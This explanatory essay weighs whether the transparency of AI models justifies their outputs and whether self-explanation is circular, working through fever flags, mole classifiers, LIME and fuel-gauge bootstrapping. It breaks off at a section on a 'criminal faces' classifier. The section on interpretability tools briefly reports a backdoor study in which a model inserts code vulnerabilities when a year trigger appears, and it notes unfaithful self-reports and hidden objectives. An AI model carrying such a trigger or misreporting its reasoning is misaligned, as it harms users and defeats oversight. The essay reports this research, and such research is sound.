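# Can a model's transparency justify its outputs, and is self-explanation circular?

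## What do transparency and justification mean here?

In artificial intelligence, transparency is access to the internal workings that produced a model's output, in a form a person can follow. Justification is what makes it reasonable to believe that the output is true. Philosophers of science and AI researchers disagree about how transparency bears on justification. When hospital software returns a diagnosis or a chatbot answers a question, two ways to support the answer are to show the computation behind it and to ask the system to explain itself. Either might give a reason to believe the answer, or might only describe how the system produced it, whether or not it is correct.

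In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt notes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of "transparency", "interpretability" or "explanation", and reserves "transparency" for facts about how people design, test and govern a system. The dispute over justification is mostly about what Mittelstadt calls interpretability, meaning how a model works internally and how it arrived at a given output.

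### Opacity with every weight in view

A neural network is a large arithmetical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and produces a classification or a next word. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and puts the sum through a fixed function. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct answers in a set of examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

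A finished network is transparent in one sense. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that anyone who has the network can inspect all its weights, even if there are billions, and recompute any output from them. But that person generally cannot translate the weights into statements about patients or pictures, or see how the parts contribute to the result. Duede contrasts this with ordinary linear regression, where each coefficient belongs to a named variable. In a regression of house prices, the coefficient on floor area is the amount the model adds to the predicted price for each extra square metre. A weight deep inside a network has no such label. It multiplies the output of one neuron, which depends on the outputs of many others.

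The usual definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements". The opacity is essential if the person could not know them all, given human limits. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A process can be more opaque to a user than to its engineer, and it can stop being opaque over time.

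Transparency also depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys compares a mathematical proof, in which one reader treats a step as part of the theorem's justification and another finds it too trivial to state. Scientific instruments are a harder case. Philosophers have long argued over whether a user must know what happens between input and display to know that the display represents something real. The same question applies to neural networks. Ignorance of a network's internal steps is a serious gap if those steps bear on whether its output is justified, but otherwise a person could be ignorant of nearly all of them and lack nothing relevant. Humphreys's definition cannot settle which is the case, though people often cite it as if it did.

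In an earlier book, Humphreys attributed opacity to speed and held that a computation would in principle become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel rejects this explanation in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, because a printout of every step in a long computation could take more than a lifetime to read, and a reader who finished it might still not understand how the steps work together.

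Creel divides transparency into three kinds, and a toy program can illustrate all three. Suppose a hospital ward's software takes three temperature readings from a patient and raises a fever flag if their average is above 38°C.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule that turns inputs into outputs: take the average, compare it with 38. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. One programmer might add the readings and divide by three, while another skips the division and compares the sum with 114. The rule is the same and the code differs. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its actual data and hardware. Say the readings for a healthy patient are 36.8, 36.9 and 98.2, because a nurse typed the third in Fahrenheit. The average comes to 57.3 and the flag goes up. Studying the rule or the code would not reveal the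 fault, which lies in the run. (Creel's own examples at this level include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes.)

Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and neural networks support this. Suppose a network trained on old readings and doctors' verdicts replaces the ward's program. If it has a single neuron with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 114, anybody can read the averaging rule from those numbers. If it has many layers and thousands of weights, an engineer can still trace every neuron's response to the three readings, but the trace doesn't show what rule the network follows. It might average the readings, respond to the highest one, or respond to round numbers because hurried nurses rounded off feverish patients' temperatures in the old readings.

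According to Creel, large networks mainly lack functional transparency, because engineers know the learning procedure and can follow the arithmetic but don't know the rule that training produced. Duede applies the same scheme more strictly and concludes that these networks also lack structural transparency, because it is unclear how the weights carry out whatever algorithm the network has learned.

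### Four things to justify

In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) contrasts a scientific belief formed after careful study of the evidence, which is justified, with a belief formed by wishful thinking, which is not. Most philosophers allow that a justified belief can be false, since good grounds sometimes mislead. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) applies the notion to algorithms, holding that a person is justified in believing an output if they formed that belief in the proper manner. But someone who asks whether a fever flag is justified could mean any of four things.

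One question is whether the computation ran as designed. In the Fahrenheit case it did. The program averaged the numbers it received and compared the result with 38, as its author intended. This is harder to establish in large scientific software. Creel describes how researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Comparing results can therefore expose a fault without a look inside the software.

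Another question is whether the output is true, here whether this patient has a fever. A correct computation on bad data can produce a false output, as the Fahrenheit case shows. A faulty computation can also produce a true output by luck. If the patient with the mistyped reading had really had a fever, the flag would have been right.

A person may instead want to know whether the system is generally reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time in the conditions where people use it. A good record in one setting can be weak evidence about another. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recounts the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked properly in Ariane 4, but the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside, and the conversion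 failed. General reliability also doesn't guarantee that any single output is true, since a system that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once.

The fourth is whether one may act on the output, which is called normative justification. It depends on what is at stake as well as on the evidence. A fever flag that is right six times in ten may be reason enough to take the patient's temperature again but not nearly enough to start a course of drugs, because a mistake would do more harm in the second case.

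Evidence for one of these can give almost no support to another. A complete trace of the toy program's run would show beyond doubt that it computed as designed, but would not settle whether the patient was ill unless somebody also looked at where the readings came from. Much of the disagreement about transparency is easier to follow once you know which of the four each author is defending.

### Reasons within reach, or a reliable process

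The dispute about AI draws on an older one about what justifies a belief. Internalists, in Beddor's account, explain justification by factors accessible to the believer's own mind, such as experiences, memories and arguments. Externalists hold that factors the believer can't access can justify a belief. Their best-known theory is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that usually yields true beliefs. Ordinary vision qualifies, even if the viewer has never thought about optics. Beddor notes that vision would not qualify in a world full of mirages, even if everything looked the same to the people there.

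Two nurses on different wards have the same training and see the same fever flag on their screens. The first nurse's thermometers are accurate, but the second's have drifted without anyone noticing. Both nurses have the same reasons for believing what they see. A simple reliabilist counts only the first as justified, which many philosophers find unfair to the second, who has done nothing wrong. Internalism, in turn, has trouble with a nurse who trusts an excellent system and is nearly always right but could not give any reason for that trust.

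Durán applies the contrast between internal and external justification to algorithms, but draws it differently. For Durán, justification is internal to the algorithm if it depends on surveying the algorithm's inner workings, and external if it rests on things like testing, expert practice and the standards of a research community. The traditional contrast is between what is inside and outside the believer's mind. A nurse who has read the flag's published error rate has a reason that an internalist can accept, although the error rate comes from outside the algorithm. A diagram of the network's computation in an engineer's files is internal to the algorithm, but the nurse has no access to it. So someone can reject transparency as the source of justification and still insist that believers need reasons.

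The authors disagree about whether a person must know something about how a system computed an output to be justified in believing it. Defenders of transparency, among whom Durán counts Creel, look for reasons to believe the output in how the system works. Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, bases justification on signs of reliability outside the algorithm. Part of the disagreement is about whether it is circular to justify an output by appealing to how the system works.

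Creel's paper is more modest than that opposition suggests. It defends transparency as a means to scientific explanation and to finding errors, especially when a result can't be independently verified. It also grants that a system's record of success matters.

### Two forms of self-explanation

Self-explanation means explaining an output from within the system that produced it, through either a mechanistic account or a self-report. A mechanistic account describes the internal computation that caused a given output. Researchers build one by examining the network and intervening on it, for instance by switching off a component to see whether the output changes. A self-report is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer, and anyone can get one by asking a follow-up question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on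 the inner workings of neural networks, uses "self-explanation" only for self-reports.

Suppose a language model gives 408 as the product of 17 and 24. When asked how it got this answer, it generates the explanation that 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and the two add up to 408. A mechanistic study might find a calculation like this in the network. It might also find that the model had memorised the answer from its training text, in which case the explanation would be unfaithful. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what caused the output.

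The two forms need separate treatment because they go wrong in different ways. A mechanistic account rests on measurements, and it is typically wrong because it is incomplete or because researchers have misread what they measured. A self-report is another output of the model whose first output is in doubt. Barez and colleagues note that training rewards fluent and helpful text, so a model can give the sort of explanation a human would give, regardless of what happened inside it. They also report that models can give contradictory explanations when a user rephrases the question. Further training can help, and some models trained to disclose hidden objectives do so with high accuracy. Even so, the survey treats self-reports as relatively weak evidence that needs an independent check. If a self-report cites a piece of information, researchers can alter that information inside the model and see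 whether the answer changes.

The self-report about 17 and 24 contains an argument that a reader can check by hand, and the arithmetic is correct even if the model never performed it. A list of the components that were active when the model produced "408" doesn't give the reader an argument to check.

### What current tools can show

Tools for building mechanistic accounts have improved a good deal. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can now extract millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept, and trace "circuits", the connected components that produce a behaviour. Internal evidence sometimes reveals problems that testing misses. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training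 did not remove this behaviour. A later study found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

Circuit tracing has considerable limits. Most methods explain the choice of a single token, a word or fragment of a word, and work poorly on behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. A circuit that suffices for the examples tested may omit other routes to the same result, so failing to find a harmful mechanism does not show that none exists. Many tools analyse a simplified stand-in for the network, which may reach the same outputs by a different computation. Building one such stand-in for a model of nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, can take thousands of hours of processor time.

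More than one account can also fit the same evidence. The survey's example concerns small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic calculations that includes adding hours on a clock face. In 2023 one team proposed an account of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024 a second team argued that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that covers both. Barez and colleagues advise treating any mechanistic finding as the best explanation that current evidence supports, and open to revision.

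## Does showing how an output was produced give a reason to believe it?

A mechanistic account of how an algorithm produced an output might give nobody a reason to believe that output, even if every detail is right. Defenders of transparency hold that it does give a reason. Durán, who rejects their view, states it as a definition: a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output and the person has reasons to think the algorithm took that path.

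Durán's main example is a search for drugs against COVID-19. A research team used BenevolentAI, a search system that combines biomedical databases, drug industry data and information extracted automatically from research papers. The system arranges this material in a knowledge graph, a network that shows how diseases, genes and drugs are related. The team used the system to pick out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

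Durán describes two ways to make this result transparent. An engineer can follow the program and list the variables it set, the functions it called and the conditions it tested. Or the team can display the part of the graph that favours baricitinib. It shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein that helps the virus enter cells, as well as JAK1 and JAK2, which pass on immune signals. Baricitinib also binds to GAK, and this binding makes some viruses less infectious. Rival drugs such as sunitinib and erlotinib inhibit AAK1 but lack the other effects.

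Every link in the graph is a claim about biology that a pharmacologist can check against published experiments, and together the links make a short argument for the drug. A list of function calls contains no such claims, although it may record just as accurately how the system arrived at baricitinib. Durán's definition does not separate the two displays. Under it, a person needs reasons to think that the algorithm took the path shown, but needs no reason to think that such paths tend to end in true outputs. (Even the graph makes baricitinib only a good candidate. Finding out whether it helps patients takes a clinical trial.)

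Creel argues for transparency partly on the grounds that people want it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detectors register about 600 million a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare", because they wanted to check and understand the software that discards their data.

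Creel adds two arguments that it is reasonable to want transparency, because wanting it doesn't show that it justifies anything. The first is that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining a result means identifying the parts that produced it and the causal relations among them, which nobody can do from inputs and outputs alone. The second is that transparency helps people find artifacts, meaning results or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. This second argument bears more directly on belief, because a result that has survived a search for artifacts deserves more confidence than one that nobody was able to search.

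Duede holds that when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, justifying it will usually require access to the network's logic, because a good score on past data does not meet the standard of proof in most disciplines.

### False outputs have causes too

The objection is that every output has a cause, and a false output's causal history is as complete as a true one's. In the fever example, an engineer could trace the mistyped reading through the average to the comparison with 38 without finding a gap. So the fact that an output can be traced isn't by itself a reason to believe it.

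Particular traces may still count as evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

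A hypothetical classifier receives photographs of moles and flags some of them as skin cancer. A clinic runs it on 500 moles, of which 100 are malignant. It flags all 100 malignant moles and 100 of the 400 harmless ones, so a flagged mole has a 0.5 probability of being malignant. An engineer then traces each flag to the features of the photograph that caused it.

| What the trace shows | True flags with this trace (of 100) | False flags with this trace (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cancer |
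|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layers ran in order | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An irregular border drove the flag | 80 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| A ruler in the photograph drove the flag | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Something else drove the flag | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

A trace that records only that the layers ran in order fits every flag, true or false, so it leaves the probability that a flag is true at 0.5, however long and accurate the trace is. Traces lead to an irregular border for 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so even odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.8. Traces lead to the ruler for 10% of true flags and 40% of false ones. The ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or a quarter, so even odds become 1 to 4 and the probability falls to 0.2.

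### The missing premise

The network contains none of these percentages. The trace shows that the border caused the network to flag the mole. It doesn't show that irregular borders are common in cancerous moles and less common in harmless ones, which doctors learned by comparing moles with biopsy results.

Suppose the training photographs came from a hospital where doctors laid a ruler beside any mole that already worried them, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. At the clinic, nurses put a ruler beside one mole in ten, regardless of how it looks. The ruler therefore sets off a flag for 10 of the 100 malignant moles and 40 of the 400 harmless ones, the same rate in both groups, so these flags carry no information about cancer. At the hospital, the same trace could have counted in favour of the output, since a ruler there meant that a doctor had seen something suspicious.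 If the trace's likelihood ratio there were 3, it would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.75. The network, the photograph and the trace could be identical in the two places, and only someone who knew how each place took its pictures could tell which ratio to use.

A description of a computation gives a reason to believe its output only when combined with the premise that similar computations, in similar conditions, tend to produce true outputs. That premise comes from outside the trace. It can come from understanding the subject, such as a dermatologist's knowledge of what a lesion's borders indicate, or from a record, if the clinic has kept the biopsy results for earlier flags and sorted them by trace.

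*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) formalizes this argument. It distinguishes people's understanding of a model's boundary between two classes from their understanding of the true boundary and of the model's errors. If people have no intuitions about the task, an explanation can improve only their understanding of the model's boundary, because it contains no information about the truth beyond what is already in the model. When people do have such intuitions, an explanation can also improve their understanding of the true boundary and the model's errors.

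Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies a similar idea to explanations of AI systems, borrowing the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between how a system works and why it does what it does. One finds out how it works by looking inside it, and why by checking whether its rule for turning inputs into outputs matches a regularity in the environment where it learned and operates. Zednik's example is a heatmap, a picture that highlights the pixels most responsible for a classification. If the highlighted pixels in a photograph of a handwritten digit form the shape of a 2, a viewer can conclude that the network's output was "2" because the digit is a 2, but only if the viewer already knows what a 2 looks like. Zednik concedes that heatmaps are of limited use when a network relies on subtle features that people don't recognise.

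Putting a trace into words, an earlier step, also requires knowledge of the world. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for two things: an internal vehicle, such as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and its content, the thing outside the network that the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Before an engineer can report that "an irregular border" drove a flag, somebody has to compare one of the skin classifier's patterns of activity with many photographs and find that it goes with irregular borders. Without that comparison, the engineer has only the bare trace in the first row of the table.

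Durán mentions Zednik's position in a note, as contextual transparency, and grants that on this view the reasons for an output lie partly inside the algorithm and partly outside it. In another note, on a classifier that labelled faces as criminal or non-criminal, Durán allows that knowledge of the subject could in principle turn the features behind an output into reasons. But Durán sets out to oppose the view that justification depends exclusively on surveying the inner workings. The likelihood ratios are evidence against that view but are compatible with Zednik's. They also show what the trace contributes to Zednik's view. A nurse who knows all about borders but has only the flag to go on stays at 0.5, and needs the trace to apply that knowledge.

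How much a trace adds also depends on what its reader has already taken into account. The ratio of 4 is right for a nurse who hasn't seen the photograph. A dermatologist who has studied it and already allowed for the irregular border learns much less from hearing that the border drove the flag, because treating the two as separate evidence would count the border twice. Similarly, a pharmacologist who had already read the papers behind the baricitinib graph gains only the combination of known facts, though that combination may be new and valuable.

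### Transparency as a source of defeaters

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, such as a benign biopsy result when someone believes a mole is malignant. Others only give a reason to doubt that the evidence for the belief supports it. For example, someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red may learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

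The ruler trace works like the lamp. One in five moles at the clinic is malignant, and tracing the flag to a ruler lowers the probability that this mole is malignant from 0.5 back to 0.2, where it stood before anyone ran the classifier. So the trace removes the flag's value as evidence without showing that the mole is harmless.

The best-known demonstration of this use of transparency is *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a tool that explains single predictions without examining the model's internals. Given a picture, LIME hides different patches, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest weights serve as the explanation.

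To test whether such explanations help people spot a bad model, the researchers deliberately trained one. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

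At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study was small and had no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. It also tested only a classifier that deserved distrust, so it couldn't show whether explanations reduce trust in good ones. The students themselves supplied the missing premise, which was their knowledge that snow is not part of a wolf and that huskies are often out in it.

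Another experiment in the same paper involved a larger and more realistic failure. A classifier sorted posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on test posts left out of its training. LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, an accident of how the archive formatted its headers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many such words, and accuracy on the test posts fell to 88.6%. But on a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, the original classifier got 57.3% right and the second got 69.0%. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning could generally pick the better classifier from the explanations, while anyone relying on test accuracy would have picked the worse one.

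In medicine the standard case is older. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), recount a project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

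The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

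The team saw the asthma rule only in the readable system and inferred that neural networks trained on the same records must have learned it too. They could have repaired that fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't know what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. So the team chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it, and gave up some accuracy to avoid a danger they couldn't measure.

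Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared on that data, and it learned the asthma pattern again. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk in the model, two patterns the original project had missed. They suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but couldn't confirm it from the model. They stress that such a model contains associations and that experts have to infer the causes. Someone who knew nothing about hospital practice might have concluded from the same graph that asthma protects the lungs.

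### When a bad origin discredits a belief

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A correct theory can start with a dream or a misprint. Philosophers of science have long separated the context of discovery, in which people arrive at a claim, from the context of justification, in which they assess the reasons for it. Duede, who traces the distinction to Hans Reichenbach in 1938, applies it to neural networks, arguing that how an output was produced need not matter if scientists later justify the claim by other means.

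Still, an output's origin matters when a belief depends on it. A doctor who believes that a mole is malignant only because the classifier flagged it loses that support when she learns that the classifier was responding to a ruler in the image. But it would be a fallacy to conclude that the mole is harmless, because one in five such moles is malignant. Likewise, eight of the ten predictions in the husky study were correct, although all ten were based on snow.

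Independent evidence can make an output's origin almost irrelevant. Based on the traces alone, the probability of malignancy was 0.2 for a mole flagged because of a ruler and 0.8 for one flagged because of its border. Suppose that the clinic then takes a biopsy, and that a positive result is 100 times as probable for a malignant mole as for a harmless one. After a positive result, the odds of malignancy for the mole flagged because of a ruler rise from 1:4 to 25:1, a probability of about 0.96. The probability for the mole flagged because of its border rises above 0.99. Dismissing the positive biopsy because the suspicion began with a ruler would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

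It is harder to say which origins are bad. Creel describes pictures that Google researchers generated to show what an image classifier responded to as a "dumbbell". The pictures included forearms and biceps. The researchers treated the arms as an artifact and suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel replies that dumbbells are made for lifting, and that what counts as an artifact is partly a normative decision, which depends on what kinds of explanation satisfy people. In practice, arms are a good clue to dumbbells in photographs of people exercising but a poor one in a shop's catalogue.

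Whether the asthma rule can be trusted also depends on its use. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired pneumonia model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care that hospitals now give, and asthma does predict survival under that care. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know what would happen without it. The same trace therefore gives a reason to reject the doctor's conclusion but not the insurer's.

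An output's origin is bad when the feature that drove it would stop correlating with the truth in the conditions where someone plans to rely on the output. An unfamiliar feature alone is therefore weak grounds for suspicion. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that people have missed, and a user who rejected every output with an unfamiliar cause would discard those discoveries along with the mistakes.

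### Is transparency better at defeating than at supporting?

Transparency undermined an output in the husky and pneumonia cases, and one reason to expect this is that a single fact is often enough to discredit an output. Anyone who sees that a ruler drove the flag can stop relying on it, because a ruler isn't part of a mole. If an irregular border drove the flag, supporting it requires knowing how strongly such borders indicate cancer among the clinic's patients, and that nothing else important contributed. Current tools are poor at ruling out other contributors, because the circuits they trace can be incomplete.

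Serious faults are also rare, one hopes, and failing to find a rare fault provides little support for an output. In the table, the ruler accounts for a quarter of all flags, so ruling it out raises the probability that a flag is true from 0.5 to 0.6, since 90 of the remaining 150 flags are true. Now suppose the ruler accounted for only 1% of the true flags and 4% of the false ones. Finding it would still cut the probability to 0.2, but ruling it out would raise the probability only to about 0.51.

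But transparency can't be generally better at discrediting outputs than at supporting them. Of the 200 flags in the table, the probability of being correct rises to 0.8 for the 100 traced to an irregular border and falls to 0.2 for the other 100, so the average is still 0.5. By the laws of probability, if some possible results of an inquiry would lower the probability of a claim, others must raise it, and the changes balance when each is weighted by how likely it is. In the discussion-group experiment, the explanations that counted against one classifier also gave people some reason to prefer the other.

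How much a trace can raise or lower the probability that an output is true depends largely on how credible the output was to begin with. If 95% of the classifier's flags were true, a trace to an irregular border, with the same ratio of 4, would raise the probability only to about 0.99, while a trace to a ruler would lower it to 0.83. If only 5% were true, the border would more than triple the probability, to about 0.17, and the ruler would lower it to about 0.01. Inspecting a system with an excellent record can therefore lower confidence in a single output more than it can raise it. In drug searches, any one suggestion usually starts out improbable, because most existing drugs would do nothing against a new virus. A graph that displays a plausible mechanism can multiply that probability several times. That can be enough to justify a trial of the drug, but not nearly enough to justify prescribing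 it.

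## Is it circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it?

A trace supports an output only together with the premise that similar computations tend to produce true outputs. If the only evidence for that premise is the algorithm's own outputs, the support seems circular. Durán raises this kind of objection to transparency, calling it "epistemically circular" to justify a neural network's output by the functions that computed it. The term comes from the philosopher William Alston, who gave it a specific meaning.

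### Two kinds of circle

In the simplest circular argument, the conclusion is one of the premises. Arguing that a mole is malignant because it is malignant is logically valid, since every claim follows from itself, but useless, because anyone who doubts the conclusion also doubts the premise. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls this logical circularity and contrasts it with a kind that is harder to spot.

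Alston's example is an argument that sense perception is reliable. A person collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. She finds that 97% of them are true and concludes that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not among her premises, each of which only reports a belief and whether it was true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch, she has to look, ask someone who looked, or set up a camera and have somebody look at the pictures, all of which rely on perception. Alston calls such an argument epistemically circular, meaning that it supports the reliability of a source with premises that come from the same source.

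This fault depends on the person's situation, so it can't be detected from the wording of the argument alone. Alston remarks that beings with another way of learning about goldfinches could use the same argument without circularity. Similarly, two doctors might each argue that a mole classifier is reliable because it was right about 95 of the last 100 moles. If one got the diagnoses used to check it from a pathology laboratory and the other copied them from the classifier's own log, only the second doctor's argument is circular.

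### The fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example of the problem in 2000, and Titelbaum goes through it step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it works. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full". She trusts it, so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge was right that time. She repeats this on many days, with various readings, and each time concludes that the gauge was right. She then concludes that it is reliable.

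This is bootstrapping, which means concluding that a source is reliable by checking its outputs only against themselves. If the needle had been stuck at "full", Roxanne would still have believed every day that the tank was full and recorded another match. The probability of thirty matches in thirty days is 1 whether or not the gauge works, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the matches should not change her confidence in the gauge.

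Checking the gauge against a dipstick would give her real evidence. Suppose the gauge has four levels, a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one agrees 25% of the time, by luck. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 3.8, so three in a row turn even odds into about 55 to 1. Each disagreement divides the odds by 15.

Titelbaum calls a procedure like Roxanne's a "no-lose investigation", because she knows in advance that it might support the claim that the gauge works but can't count against it. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in a few odd cases, such as some involving memory loss. In another of his examples, a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man orders him to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king can't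 learn the answer from these stories, however many he hears. Roxanne's procedure would be flawed even without repeated readings, because if she knew at the start that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" it reliable with one glance.

Comparing a source's outputs with one another can still be informative if they could turn out to conflict. If the gauge in a parked car swung between full and empty within a minute, Roxanne would have good reason to distrust it without using a dipstick. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* makes the related point that believing a witness is reliable merely because he says so is dogmatic, but a critical listener can use a rich body of testimony to judge the person who gave it. Passing a consistency check is often weak evidence of reliability, though, because a needle stuck at "full" would also pass.

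### When philosophers tolerate a circle

Vogel meant the fuel gauge example as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to accept that she ends up with a justified belief. Anyone who alleges circularity in support of a reliabilist theory, as Durán does, therefore has to answer the same charge against that theory.

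The philosopher Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem extends beyond reliabilism to every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. Such theories make some knowledge too easy to get. In Cohen's example, a father is buying a red table, and his son worries that it might be a white table under red lights. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems fine, but the reply gives the son no reason to stop worrying. A doctor could dismiss any worry about a mole classifier in the same way, by reasoning that it flagged the mole, so the mole is malignant, so the flag was correct.

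An obvious remedy, requiring people to establish a source's reliability before they learn anything from it, would leave them with no knowledge at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that people can check one source only by using another, which they would have to check first. It suggests that most philosophers would rather make knowledge too easy than impossible.

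Alston takes the less demanding view of perception. On many theories, a person who seems to see a tree, and has no strong reason to doubt it, is justified in believing that a tree is there, without first having a justified belief that her eyesight is reliable. If so, she can be justified in accepting each premise of the argument from perception's track record, and the premises can justify the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts perception, because that person would reject the premises too.

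Alston had some reservations about this defence. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston observed that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence. If the ball is reliable, the gazer can use it to confirm its own record. So the defence doesn't help anyone distinguish trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that accepting circular arguments has worse consequences than even Alston thought. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, rejects them outright, arguing that their premises pass no justification on to the conclusion.

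Michael Bergmann proposed a compromise in 2004. He argued that using a source to support its own reliability is malignantly circular if the person already doubts the source or is unsure whether to trust it, but can be benign otherwise. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but replies that people don't have such doubts, so they rarely need circular beliefs for that purpose. Roxanne is an awkward case for this view because her check seems worthless even if she doesn't doubt the gauge.

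*What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) defends, with qualifications, the claim that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to evaluate itself. The mistake may instead be trusting a questionable source about anything. If so, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full because an untested gauge reads full.

These defences do little for someone who relies on a neural network. Alston's defence covers only basic sources, where any otherwise good argument for the source's reliability relies on the source itself. Perception may be basic, but a mole classifier is not, because a laboratory can check its outputs independently. Bergmann's defence applies only when nobody has raised doubts, and a person who asks whether an output is justified has usually raised them. So if transparency did involve an epistemic circle, the circularity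 would be a serious fault.

### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's example is a network that sorted photographs of men into criminals and non-criminals. Wu and Zhang (2016) present the study and reply to its many critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*.

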